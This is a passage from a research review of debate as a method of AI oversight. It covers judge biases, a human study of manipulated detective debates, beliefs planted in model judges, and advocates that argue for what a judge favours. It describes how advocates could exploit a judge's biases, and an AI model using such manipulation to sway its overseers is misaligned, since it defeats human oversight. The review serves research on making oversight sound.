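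Faulty tests could explain part of the February failure on programming, because the later study used problems with more reliable tests. The switch from accuracy to macro-F1 probably explains little, since accuracy also rose in the later study's successful pairings.

Finding the cause would require running both formats with the same models on the same corrected tasks. The most useful missing result is how well a strong judge does in a two-proposer debate when both solutions are wrong. Without it, nobody knows whether better models fixed the February failure or the researchers stopped using the format that produced it.

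### Objections to the later study

*When does debate help a weak judge?* answers the commenter who questioned macro-F1 with both Youden's J and a calculation. For Qwen3.5 on programming, random verdicts with the same acceptance rates as the judges' would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. That gap is about one point, compared with 14 points in the experiment.

They also give the plain accuracy figures. Debate beat consultancy by about 11 points in both puzzle pairings, by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models on programming, and by 2.5 and 5.0 points in the two successful mathematics pairings. These gains are statistically significant, so the metric did not create the effect, though it does make some of the gains look larger. One of their supporting examples is doubtful, because they describe Opus 4.5 as a judge that always agreed with the consultant, but in the paper's own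 figures it rejected about one solution in seven.

The same commenter argued that a critic allowed to agree with the proposer is only a "scaffolded grader", one model checking another's work with some extra steps. The commenter said oversight research should test advocates that have a reason to mislead the judge. The researchers accept that their debates aren't adversarial. They chose the format to give consultancy a fair chance, and they plan to train models under both arrangements. Under their proposal, the proposer and critic compete for reward when they disagree, earn nothing when they agree on a right answer, and both lose when they agree on a wrong one.

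The commenter seems right that these results are good evidence that a second opinion can improve grading, but much weaker evidence that debate can control a model that would deceive its judge. A shop checking its refund rulings needs only the second opinion, as long as the critic has no stake in the outcome.

Another commenter pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same model family. This might help debate by making the critic's reasoning easier for the judge to understand, but the two might also miss the same errors. The researchers thought shared errors more likely and promised to test critics and judges from different families. Debate could work better in those tests than it does here, because a critic from another family might catch mistakes that one from the judge's own family would miss.

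### A second group's experiment

The closest thing to an independent replication is Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), though it tests something different. It measures whether debate helps a weak judge choose correct solutions more often when there are many to choose from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each task, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read the task and the debate, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The critic had to attack every solution and could not concede.

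On the programming tasks, when the solution the judge rated highest was chosen without a critic, adding more candidates made the judge more confident in the chosen solution but made that solution less likely to be right. Adding a critic reversed this. Critics also generally improved the choice on ARC-AGI puzzles and on formal proofs in the language Lean. Debate worked better than giving the proposer a similar amount of extra text to think in on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on the Lean proofs.

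Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs, whereas Elasky and colleagues found no effect. The rule against conceding may explain the difference. A critic that must attack correct solutions will raise false objections, and a rebuttal gives the judge a reason to discount them. In the Palaestra experiments, critics wrongly objected in only about 1–2% of puzzle debates and 3–11% of programming debates, so rebuttals had less to correct.

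Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiment, chosen because Sonnet often failed them, and found similar trends on 30 more chosen at random. It measured whether the chosen solution was right, not how often the judge's verdicts were right. A judge can misjudge many solutions and still rank a correct one first, so these results support the value of a critic but don't confirm the Palaestra scores.

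### Testing a critic and judge before use

Elasky and colleagues propose an audit for anyone thinking of adding debate to a judge:

1. Collect a small set of typical cases with known answers.
2. Have the judge rule on each proposed answer without speeches, and have the critic agree or disagree with the same answers. Compare their scores.
3. If the critic does clearly better, run short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only repeats them.
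4. Use debate only if both results are good. More rounds are unlikely to rescue a critic with no advantage or a judge that doesn't check.

The shop could do this with old refund disputes in which the truth later came out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its judge scores 0.70 from the file and proposed ruling alone. If its critic scores 0.85, debate is worth trying. If the critic scores 0.71, the shop can skip debate and save the money. If the shop can afford to use the stronger model as the judge, it should test that too.

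The audit needs more evidence, because the researchers derived it from the same five pairings it explains and have not reported using it to predict the result for a new one. Reading transcripts may also be falsely reassuring, since a judge can write out a convincing check of a rule that isn't in the program. A more direct test is to plant some false objections among the critiques and count how often the judge accepts them.

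The audit also requires known answers. A shop may have enough settled cases, and programmers can run tests, but a laboratory that wants to reward good research proposals has no known answers for most of them. It would have to audit the critic and judge on easier tasks and hope that the results carry over to research proposals.

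## Do speaking order, length and style move the verdict?

Speaking order, length and style can all move a verdict without adding useful evidence. The size of their effect is less certain, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it is better to speak first or last.

Research on judges covers six biases of this kind. The examples use the refund dispute over the cracked coffee machine:

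| Bias | What the judge does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Favours a side because of where it comes in the transcript | Grants the refund when the customer's advocate comes first, and refuses it when the same speeches appear in the opposite order |
| Verbosity | Favours the longer speech, whatever the extra text adds | Prefers the courier's case because it fills two pages, though half a page would make the same points |
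| Anchoring | Measures everything against the first information received | Hears early that the courier recorded an undamaged parcel, and gives the later photographs too little weight |
| Pro-jargon | Takes technical language as a sign of rigour | Trusts "a structural discontinuity in the polymer housing" more than "a crack in the plastic" |
| Fallacy oversight | Accepts reasoning that doesn't hold up | Agrees that the customer must be lying because he once returned a toaster |
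| Bandwagon | Sides with the majority | Grants the refund because the advocate says most people would |

### 369 people and four detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests verbosity, anchoring, jargon and fallacy oversight on human judges. The researchers generated one ordinary debate for each of four detective stories, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of these biases. They left the scene reconstructions and the opponent's speeches unchanged. For each story and bias, they wrote two versions for the advocate accusing the culprit and two for the advocate accusing an innocent suspect. This produced 64 manipulated debates, or 68 with the ordinary ones.

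An advocate exploited anchoring by returning repeatedly to one fact from its opening and asking whether the other side's evidence outweighed it. In the jargon versions, advocates gave ordinary facts forensic-sounding labels. In the fallacy versions, they used one of seven fallacies, such as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim or presenting two options as the only ones. The verbose advocate added a second relevant reason, with supporting facts. This changed more than the style, and a judge who gives weight to the extra reason may be reasoning well.

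Each participant judged one debate without seeing the story and earned an extra 50 cents for picking the side that accused the real culprit. The researchers collected 400 verdicts and excluded 29 people who read implausibly fast and 2 who failed a question about the story.

Across the remaining 369 people, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The separate estimates are much less certain:

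| Bias | Shift towards the manipulated side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy oversight | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

All four intervals include zero, so no single bias had a statistically significant effect. Each estimate depends on only 72 to 76 manipulated verdicts, too few to rank the biases.

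The overall figure is half the difference between two percentages:

shift = ½ × (share choosing the first speaker when the first speaker is manipulated − share choosing the first speaker when the second speaker is manipulated)

The first speaker was chosen by 66.9% of people when the first speaker manipulated and 49.7% when the second speaker did, and half the difference is 8.6 points. In the ordinary debates, 70.8% chose the first speaker. Compared with that, manipulation raised the second speaker's share by 21 points and lowered the first speaker's by 4. The 70.8% comes from only 72 people, and if the true share were ten points lower, manipulation would have helped both speakers. These results therefore don't clearly show that manipulation helps an advocate who speaks first.

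The opponent also couldn't point out fallacies or translate the jargon into plain language, since its speeches stayed the same. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent exposes such tricks, so the study mainly shows that people don't correct for them on their own.

Few participants noticed the manipulation. They reported biased behaviour in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the ordinary ones. In the manipulated debates, only 30% identified the manipulated side and 11% the technique used. People who identified the manipulated side were less likely to have chosen it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they were asked about bias after giving their verdicts, and someone who has just rejected an advocate may be readier to call it biased. Familiarity with the technique made no difference, and the people who were most confident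 in their verdicts were right less than half the time.

### Keeping the manipulations that worked

Six models judged the debates before any person saw them. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed it the other way. They regenerated each rejected debate until it passed.

The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on at least one judge. Typical jargon or long-windedness would probably move people less. The selection of tricks can't have created the human result by itself, because the participants played no part in it. Training could select tricks in a similar way, since an advocate rewarded for winning will keep whatever persuades the judge. The figure is probably too high for ordinary advocates, but it could be too low for advocates that have learned from thousands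 of debates.

An appendix gives the model judges' verdicts, from which these totals can be calculated:

| Debates | Model verdicts for the real culprit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Manipulated in favour of the right answer | 150 of 192 (78%) |
| Manipulated in favour of the wrong answer | 53 of 192 (28%) |

The models shifted by about 25 points under the formula used for people, roughly three times as much as people did. That comparison is unfair to the models, because the rule for selecting debates guaranteed that their verdicts would move in this direction. The rule also counted a verdict that flipped by chance as a success. A fair test would need models that had no part in choosing the debates.

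Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed its verdict in 4 of the 64 manipulated debates, while GPT-5.4 did so in 23. Four stories are too few to say which model is better in general, but a team choosing a judge could run a similar test on its own cases.

### Is it better to speak first or last?

The people in the detective study seemed to favour the first speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the advocate with the right answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the ordinary debates, where the figures were 75% and 32%.

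The researchers say that their design balances speaking order, but they never reversed the order within a story. The advocate with the right answer always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories, and 51% and 29% in the second pair. The gap could be an order effect, or the second pair could be harder. The model judges did not favor the first speaker, choosing that side in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on the ordinary debates.

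*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite advantage when a model judged alternating debates. The debates covered 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue work that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models debated each other in every pairing, with three speeches each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged them.

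If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145 of the 290 debates in each pairing. It won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In a three-round alternating debate, the second speaker has the last word and can reply to three speeches, while the first speaker can reply to only two. The second speaker also had the last word in the detective debates, but both sides followed fixed plans and could not adapt to what the other had just written. This may help explain why speaking second brought no visible advantage there.

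Part of the second speaker's advantage that Carro and colleagues measured may come from the sides the advocates defended. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose values conflicted with the speaker's usual view. It often switched to the side this judge would presumably like, which left its usual view to the second speaker. But the actual judge was told to be objective and did not adopt the described values. The same study found that advocates were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, so the second speaker may often have had the easier case.

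The researchers let each model open in turn, but if both models choose the same side when they open, the effect of speaking order still can't be separated from the effect of the side. A cleaner test would fix each model's side and run each debate twice, with a different opener each time. Without right answers to compare the verdicts with, the study also can't show whether the second speaker's advantage made them less accurate.

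### When the judge argues with a critic

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an exchange with a critic can make a judge less consistent. In its experiment, a judge scores two answers to a question, a critic comments on the scores, and the judge can then revise them. The exchange has three rounds, and the critic is encouraged to disagree. Neither model is assigned an answer to defend, so this is closer to a reviewer challenging a judge than to two advocates arguing before one.

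The researchers tested for position, verbosity, bandwagon and chain-of-thought bias. Chain-of-thought bias is a change in the verdict when the judge first has to reason through the task on its own. For each bias, they changed the prompt and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. For example, they swapped the two answers to test position bias, and added a sentence saying that most people preferred one of them to test bandwagon bias.

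They also tested a meta-judge, a model that reads independent verdicts from several judges and either selects one or writes its own. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The critic was a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, and the meta-judge wrote its own verdict after reading four others. The figures are percentages of verdicts that stayed the same:

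| Bias | Judge alone | After one exchange | After three exchanges | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 79.3 | 66.7 | 64.8 | 81.9 |
| Verbosity | 71.6 | 63.7 | 59.8 | 76.2 |
| Bandwagon | 74.6 | 66.7 | 70.4 | 77.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 83.5 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 83.7 |

Ma and colleagues tested nine pairings of judge and critic on two datasets, and consistency fell after the first exchange in all 72 comparisons. The drops ranged from less than one point to 20 points, and later rounds generally didn't reverse them. The drop also affected DeepSeek-V3, one of the most capable models they tested. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current judges may behave differently.

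The meta-judge did less well with other models. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.3-70B was less consistent when given the same four verdicts than when judging alone, in tests of every bias except position. Across all the tests, meta-judges were slightly less consistent than single judges, usually by no more than two points. Giving meta-judges more verdicts helped, especially against position bias.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure can't separate bias from randomness. If a critic argues one point in one run and a different point in the next, the verdicts will differ more often, even if the judge ignores the order of the answers. Extra randomness would explain the similar drop on all four tests. Combining several independent verdicts should reduce randomness, which would also explain why larger pools helped the meta-judge. Running the debate twice with an identical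 prompt would show how many verdicts change through randomness alone.

The measure also doesn't capture accuracy, since a judge can be consistently wrong. Still, a verdict that depends on which answer comes first is a problem for a shop, whether the cause is bias or chance.

### Adding a critic without position bias

The researchers then used a critic designed to have no position bias, which they made by applying a method called PINE to an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat. PINE changes how the model represents the order of its input so that it treats the two answers alike in either position. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. CALM-Alignment is a set of 439 answer pairs with human preferences.

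| Judge | Dataset | Judge alone | Own copy as critic, three exchanges | PINE critic, three exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | 79.3 | 64.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | CALM-Alignment | 79.3 | 69.2 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MT-Bench | 81.4 | 72.7 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | CALM-Alignment | 82.3 | 69.0 | 78.8 |

The PINE critic prevented most of the loss, but it improved little on a judge working alone, and Llama remained less consistent on CALM-Alignment. The main results don't include the same Qwen model without PINE, so some of the benefit could come from using a different critic, perhaps one whose objections the judge found easier to dismiss. The researchers tested this critic only against position bias. Adding its verdict to the meta-judge's pool didn't make much difference.

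### Confidence

A confident tone might also sway a judge, but *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) doesn't test this. It defines confidence as the probability that a model assigns to each token as it writes. A judge reading the transcript can't see these probabilities, and a model can write a very assertive sentence while assigning low probabilities to its tokens.

The researchers tested whether these probabilities reveal bad reasoning. In debates about how to score written answers, one model proposed a reading, another criticised it, and a separate model marked serious failures in their reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, confidence separated failures from sound reasoning at 0.804 for the proposer and 0.634 for the critic. Low confidence could therefore help a chair decide which of a proposer's speeches to check, but it is a much weaker sign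 of bad reasoning in a critic's.

### What each remedy fixes

Swapping the order and judging again, as in the science-fiction debates, detects position bias in the transcript, but it doesn't show which verdict is right when the two differ. When the judges in Ma and colleagues' study worked alone, 18% to 28% of their verdicts changed after a swap. Anyone using similar judges on equally close cases would therefore need another way to settle many disputes.

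Swapping also requires speeches that make sense in either order. In an alternating debate, a swap would put the second speaker's replies before the speeches they answer. Running a new debate with the other side opening avoids this, but it takes more compute and produces different arguments, so a changed verdict may be due to the arguments rather than the order.

Simultaneous speeches take away the second speaker's extra reply and last word. The judge can still favour whichever speech is printed first, so Carro and colleagues swapped the order in their simultaneous debates as well. The format can also change which model does well. GPT-4o had a higher rating in simultaneous debates than in alternating ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in alternating debates.

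Length limits address verbosity, and they become more important if critics learn during training that longer speeches win. A limit works reliably only if it is enforced, but Carro and colleagues just told their advocates to stay within about 200 words. A strict limit can also exclude useful evidence. In the detective debates, it would have cut the verbose advocate's second reason, which was relevant to the case. Length limits also don't prevent jargon and fallacies, which fit easily into a short speech.

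Hiding the advocates' identities stops a judge from favouring a well-known model by name. Ma and colleagues, for example, didn't tell their judges which models had written the answers. But a judge can still prefer a familiar writing style, and anonymity has no effect on bandwagon bias, because an anonymous advocate can still write that most customers agree with it. Removing such claims, or requiring a source for them, would address that bias more directly.

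None of these measures stops anchoring, jargon or fallacies. The detective study suggests having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide, but it didn't test this. Its results seem to give the idea only limited support. Participants who based their verdicts on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but most of them were judging the two easier stories. In manipulated debates, these participants still chose the manipulated side 69% of the time. A more direct test would repeat the detective debates with an opponent that can read the manipulated speeches and object to them.

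## How do prior beliefs of judge and advocates bias the verdict?

A judge who holds a false belief before a debate is less likely to reach the right verdict than one who holds a true belief. In an October 2026 experiment, debate narrowed this gap for people but widened it for some model judges. Model advocates also seem to win more often when they argue for what they already believe.

### Ten scientific topics

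*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* records every judge's verdict before and after the debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Each pair has one true and one false statement on a narrow point, and the false one fits a mistaken broader belief about the topic.

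For example, one false general belief is that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. It goes with a pair of statements about the United States. The true one is that the country banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds of simultaneous speeches of up to 100 words each. Each copy had to argue from the general belief behind its statement. In the supersonic debate, one advocate cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, while the other insisted that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

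Human judges first said which general belief they held, then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading one debate or questioning one consultant, they chose again. The researchers kept the numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs roughly equal.

### How people changed their minds

Among the 92 people who judged a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. But average confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

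Debate did better than consultancy because it overturned fewer right verdicts, 4 of 38 compared with 18 of 41. Consultancy corrected a slightly larger share of wrong verdicts, 16 of 39 compared with 19 of 54 for debate. Rahman and colleagues found much the same pattern among people with mainstream views on COVID-19. These two experiments on different topics suggest that an opponent mainly stops a judge from being talked out of a right answer.

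The two studies had different results for people who started with a false belief. Rahman and colleagues found no clear advantage for debate among people sceptical of the scientific consensus. In the newer experiment, accuracy among people with a false general belief rose from 20% to 44% after debate and fell from 38% to 34% after consultancy. Among people with a true general belief, it rose from 62% to 70% after debate. None of these changes was statistically significant on its own.

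The difference may arise because debate corrects weakly held beliefs more easily than firm ones. Many people have firm views about COVID-19, but few do about mirror-image molecules, and the researchers chose unfamiliar topics partly for this reason. Judges with low initial confidence also gained about four points more from debate than confident ones, though that gap could be due to chance.

The 16-point gain is probably too high. Two other groups, of 127 and 105 people, also gave verdicts before and after reading a debate, as the first stage of experiments on group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. No group answered twice without reading arguments, but the consultancy result suggests that a second chance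 to answer doesn't raise accuracy by itself.

The researchers also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a different point within the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the debated question. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the evidence is weak because 58.4% was not significantly above chance and the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 15 points.

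### Are people better judges than models?

The researchers then gave the same debates to model judges without telling them what to believe. The table compares these judges with the people in the main debate group. The harm and rescue rates follow from the published percentages.

| Judge | Right before | Harm rate | Rescue rate | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 10.5% | 35.2% | 57.6% |
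| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 10.5% | 17.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 6.4% | 29.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 6.1% | 62.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 1.2% | 43.3% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 0% | 42.9% | 96.0% |

Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant (p = 0.044). GPT-5.2's 13 rescued verdicts may come from as few as seven questions, because each pair of statements produced two verdicts, one for each order of the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not quite significant (p = 0.068), and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

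People and Claude Sonnet 4 had the same harm rate. People started below 50% accuracy, so their rescue rate of 35% easily outweighed the harm. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 85.3%, where breaking even takes a rescue rate nearly six times the harm rate. A judge with the same starting accuracy and the human rates would have fallen to 81.5%. With the rates from all 324 people, it would have fallen to 76.8%, below Claude Sonnet 4's actual result.

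The difference in starting accuracy can therefore explain most, and perhaps all, of the contrast between people and this model. The calculation assumes that both rates would stay the same at a different starting accuracy. That is doubtful, because a judge who already gets 85% right is probably getting only the hardest questions wrong. Still, people had more errors to correct, so these results don't show that they are better at judging debates.

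A model that starts with high accuracy can still improve. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained because they almost never abandoned a right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of its 16 wrong verdicts, the highest correction rate in the table, but it also changed 11 of its 180 right verdicts to wrong ones.

Three small open-weight models did worse. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, although only Gemma's fall was significant. Their starting points can't explain this, because Gemma would have ended between 70% and 74% at the human rates.

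Gemma's fall seems to come mainly from the order of the speeches. After debate, it was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first in each round, and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Since the speeches were simultaneous, the models apparently favoured whichever speech they read first, which is a position bias rather than an effect of prior beliefs.

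### Planting a belief in a model

Most model judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left few false beliefs to study. The researchers therefore assigned beliefs through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Half of the judges received the true general belief and half the false one. The prompt instructed them to answer from that perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

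The table shows accuracy before and after debate, in percentages:

| Judge | True belief planted | False belief planted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
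| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 → 70.0 | 25.2 → 32.5 | 53.1 → 51.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.0 → 62.0 | 11.3 → 17.5 | 44.2 → 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 → 74.1 | 44.7 → 13.5 | 63.1 → 43.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy hardly changed, because debate made judges with a true initial belief slightly more accurate and those with a false one less accurate. The researchers call this polarisation, since each group moved further towards its initial belief.

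Neither shift was significant for Claude Sonnet 4 on the question debated. When the final question concerned a different point in the same topic, the shifts grew to about 8 points up and 9 points down, and both were significant at the usual threshold before correction for multiple tests. The evidence is much stronger for GPT-5.2, with shifts of 13 points up and 11 points down (p < 0.001 for each). It was also the only model that debate significantly helped when it had no planted belief.

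The other models did not polarise. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate whichever belief they held, and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Llama's and Gemma's accuracy moved towards chance from above and below, while Qwen became less accurate in both groups.

Consultancy had the reverse effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its prior belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when that belief was false. It often went along with the only advocate it heard. In a debate, the judge always hears a case for what it already believes, so it can accept that case and dismiss the other.

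Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence fell by a few points after debate in both groups, even as its choices moved towards the planted belief. With the false belief planted in several ways at once, Qwen's confidence rose from 93 to 98 while its accuracy fell from 31% to 4%. A system that sends uncertain cases to a person would therefore miss many of Qwen's errors. People's confidence was a better guide to accuracy. Keeping only their verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised their accuracy from 61% to 74%.

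### When polarisation helps

The averages in the table depend on the researchers' decision to give half of the judges a false belief. If q is the share of cases in which the judge's belief is true, then

change in accuracy = q × (change with a true belief) + (1 − q) × (change with a false belief)

For GPT-5.2, the two changes are +13.1 and −11.1 points, so debate adds one point when q is 0.5, adds about 9.5 when q is 0.85, and subtracts about 6.3 when q is 0.2. The same tendency can therefore make a well-informed judge more accurate and a misinformed one less accurate.

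A judge can be accurate on average and still be unfair to one side. Suppose the refund shop's judge believes that customers who report damage are honest, and they are in fact honest in 85% of disputes. Polarisation would raise the judge's overall accuracy, but it would also make the other 15% harder for the courier to win, however good the courier's evidence. The shop should measure accuracy separately for disputes the customer ought to win and disputes the courier ought to win.

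### Does a planted belief behave like a real one?

When GPT-5.2 was prompted with a false belief, it chose the matching false statement 83% of the time before debate and 94% afterwards, but there is good reason to doubt that debate strengthened the belief. A prompt stating that supersonic aircraft don't exist gives GPT-5.2 a role to play and leaves its knowledge of Concorde intact. Debate may simply help it play that role more faithfully, because the advocates had to argue from the two general beliefs, and their speeches show the judge which specific statement fits its instructions.

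GPT-5.2 also corrected its own errors far more readily than planted ones. It corrected 13 of its 30 wrong verdicts (43%) when no belief was planted, but 6 of 165 (4%) when a false belief was planted. All five proprietary models corrected planted errors at a lower rate, although the difference was small for GPT-4o. The polarisation finding may therefore apply more to models that follow instructions to hold a view than to models that are simply mistaken.

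The researchers acknowledge that some of their results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions, since judges were prompted both to keep a perspective and to revise it. Rahman and colleagues also gave model judges human-like beliefs, but those judges were more accurate than either people or models without such beliefs. Results could depend heavily on how a prompt describes a belief and how far that belief overrides the model's knowledge.

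The researchers also tried to plant beliefs in the open-weight models by altering their internal activity, rather than relying on the prompt alone. They recorded a model's activity while it answered as a particular character, such as a sceptic with a lifelong fear of flying, and found the direction in which this activity differed from the model's normal activity. They then kept the model's activity from falling below a set level in that direction. Used alone, this method instilled false beliefs only weakly in Llama and Qwen, which chose the matching false statement 34% and 37% of the time, respectively. It also seems to have damaged Gemma's knowledge. Gemma's accuracy before debate was 61.5% even with characters chosen to hold true beliefs, compared with 72.3% without the intervention.

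A better test would use mistakes that a model makes without prompting. It would need a larger set of difficult questions, because the proprietary models made only 14 to 30 such mistakes each in this experiment.

### When the judge already knows the AI's answer

A judge can also pick up a belief from the system it is supposed to check. In both experiments in *Confirmation bias*, participants knew that an AI was usually but not always right.

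In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which answered three of the four correctly. Half of them first read a model-written argument for each answer, much like a debate with opening speeches but no rebuttals.

After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, though it did make people less deferential to the model. On average, the odds they gave to its answer roughly tripled, compared with a fivefold rise among people who had not read the arguments.

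An exploratory analysis found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. But their probability estimates were less accurate overall, because extra doubt about a model that is right 75% of the time is usually misplaced. Opposing arguments may therefore be most useful for catching rare errors, which an average over all questions can easily hide.

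The second experiment gave people much more time. 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

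Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. This happened even in a later group that could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer. The researchers suspect that people took support for any one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. The small model judge in the fictional-worlds experiment made a similar mistake when a fact-checker confirmed an irrelevant detail.

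Another possible explanation, besides confirmation bias, is that web searches turn up misleading evidence on the same questions that misled GPT-4, so even an unbiased researcher could get them wrong. Ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time overall. Scoring a larger group like this on only the questions GPT-4 got wrong would help to separate the two explanations.

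The researchers also warn that a judge can be influenced by the AI's answer without seeing it. A judge who can guess the system's answer, and who expects it to be right, may lean towards it before the first speech. When advocates have assigned sides, a shop can at least hide which ruling its system recommends. This isn't possible in proposer-critic debate, because the judge knows which answer the stronger model proposed.

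Sometimes a prior belief is useful knowledge. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people helped by a model did better than people or the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants were less likely to be right if they talked to the model for more than one turn. This suggests that many successful participants relied on their own knowledge where they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

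### Advocates who argue for what they believe

The advocates' beliefs could affect a debate even if the judge had none. Carro and colleagues asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, such as whether a doctor should perform an operation that the patient's insurance won't cover. They asked each question several times and in different wordings, kept the 145 that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

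In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides of every question. Each model had two Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess: one for debates in which it defended its belief and one for debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models had a higher rating when they defended their belief. The researchers see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

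A second test complicates that conclusion. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. It tended to prefer the arguments against the belief and found them clearer and more relevant, even though they had won less often. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to models.

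The judge's own beliefs offer a simpler explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged all the debates, chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If Haiku and the four advocates share many moral views, such as that a judge shouldn't take a bribe, an advocate defending its own belief would usually be defending Haiku's too, and would win more often without being more persuasive.

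Haiku's consistency could also mean that one side of most questions has the stronger case. To find out, researchers could ask the judge for its view before the debate, then compare the advocates only on questions where the judge disagrees with them.

Advocates can also adapt to what they think the judge believes. When Carro and colleagues described a judge with opposing values, models often abandoned their own beliefs, which they seldom did without that description. If both advocates know the judge's leaning and can choose their side, they may both choose the side the judge favors. The October 2026 experiment avoided this by assigning the sides and not telling the advocates what the judge believed.

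### When everyone shares the same error

If models do argue better for what they believe, debate favours the truth only where their beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4.5 presumably believes, correctly, that Concorde carried passengers, so the copy defending that statement could argue for what it believed, while the other had to argue against it. On a question that Opus gets wrong, the copy assigned the true answer would have to argue against its own belief, while its opponent argued sincerely.

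A judge from the same model family might well share the mistake. Polarisation would then push the judge further towards the mistake the more persuasive advocate was already defending.

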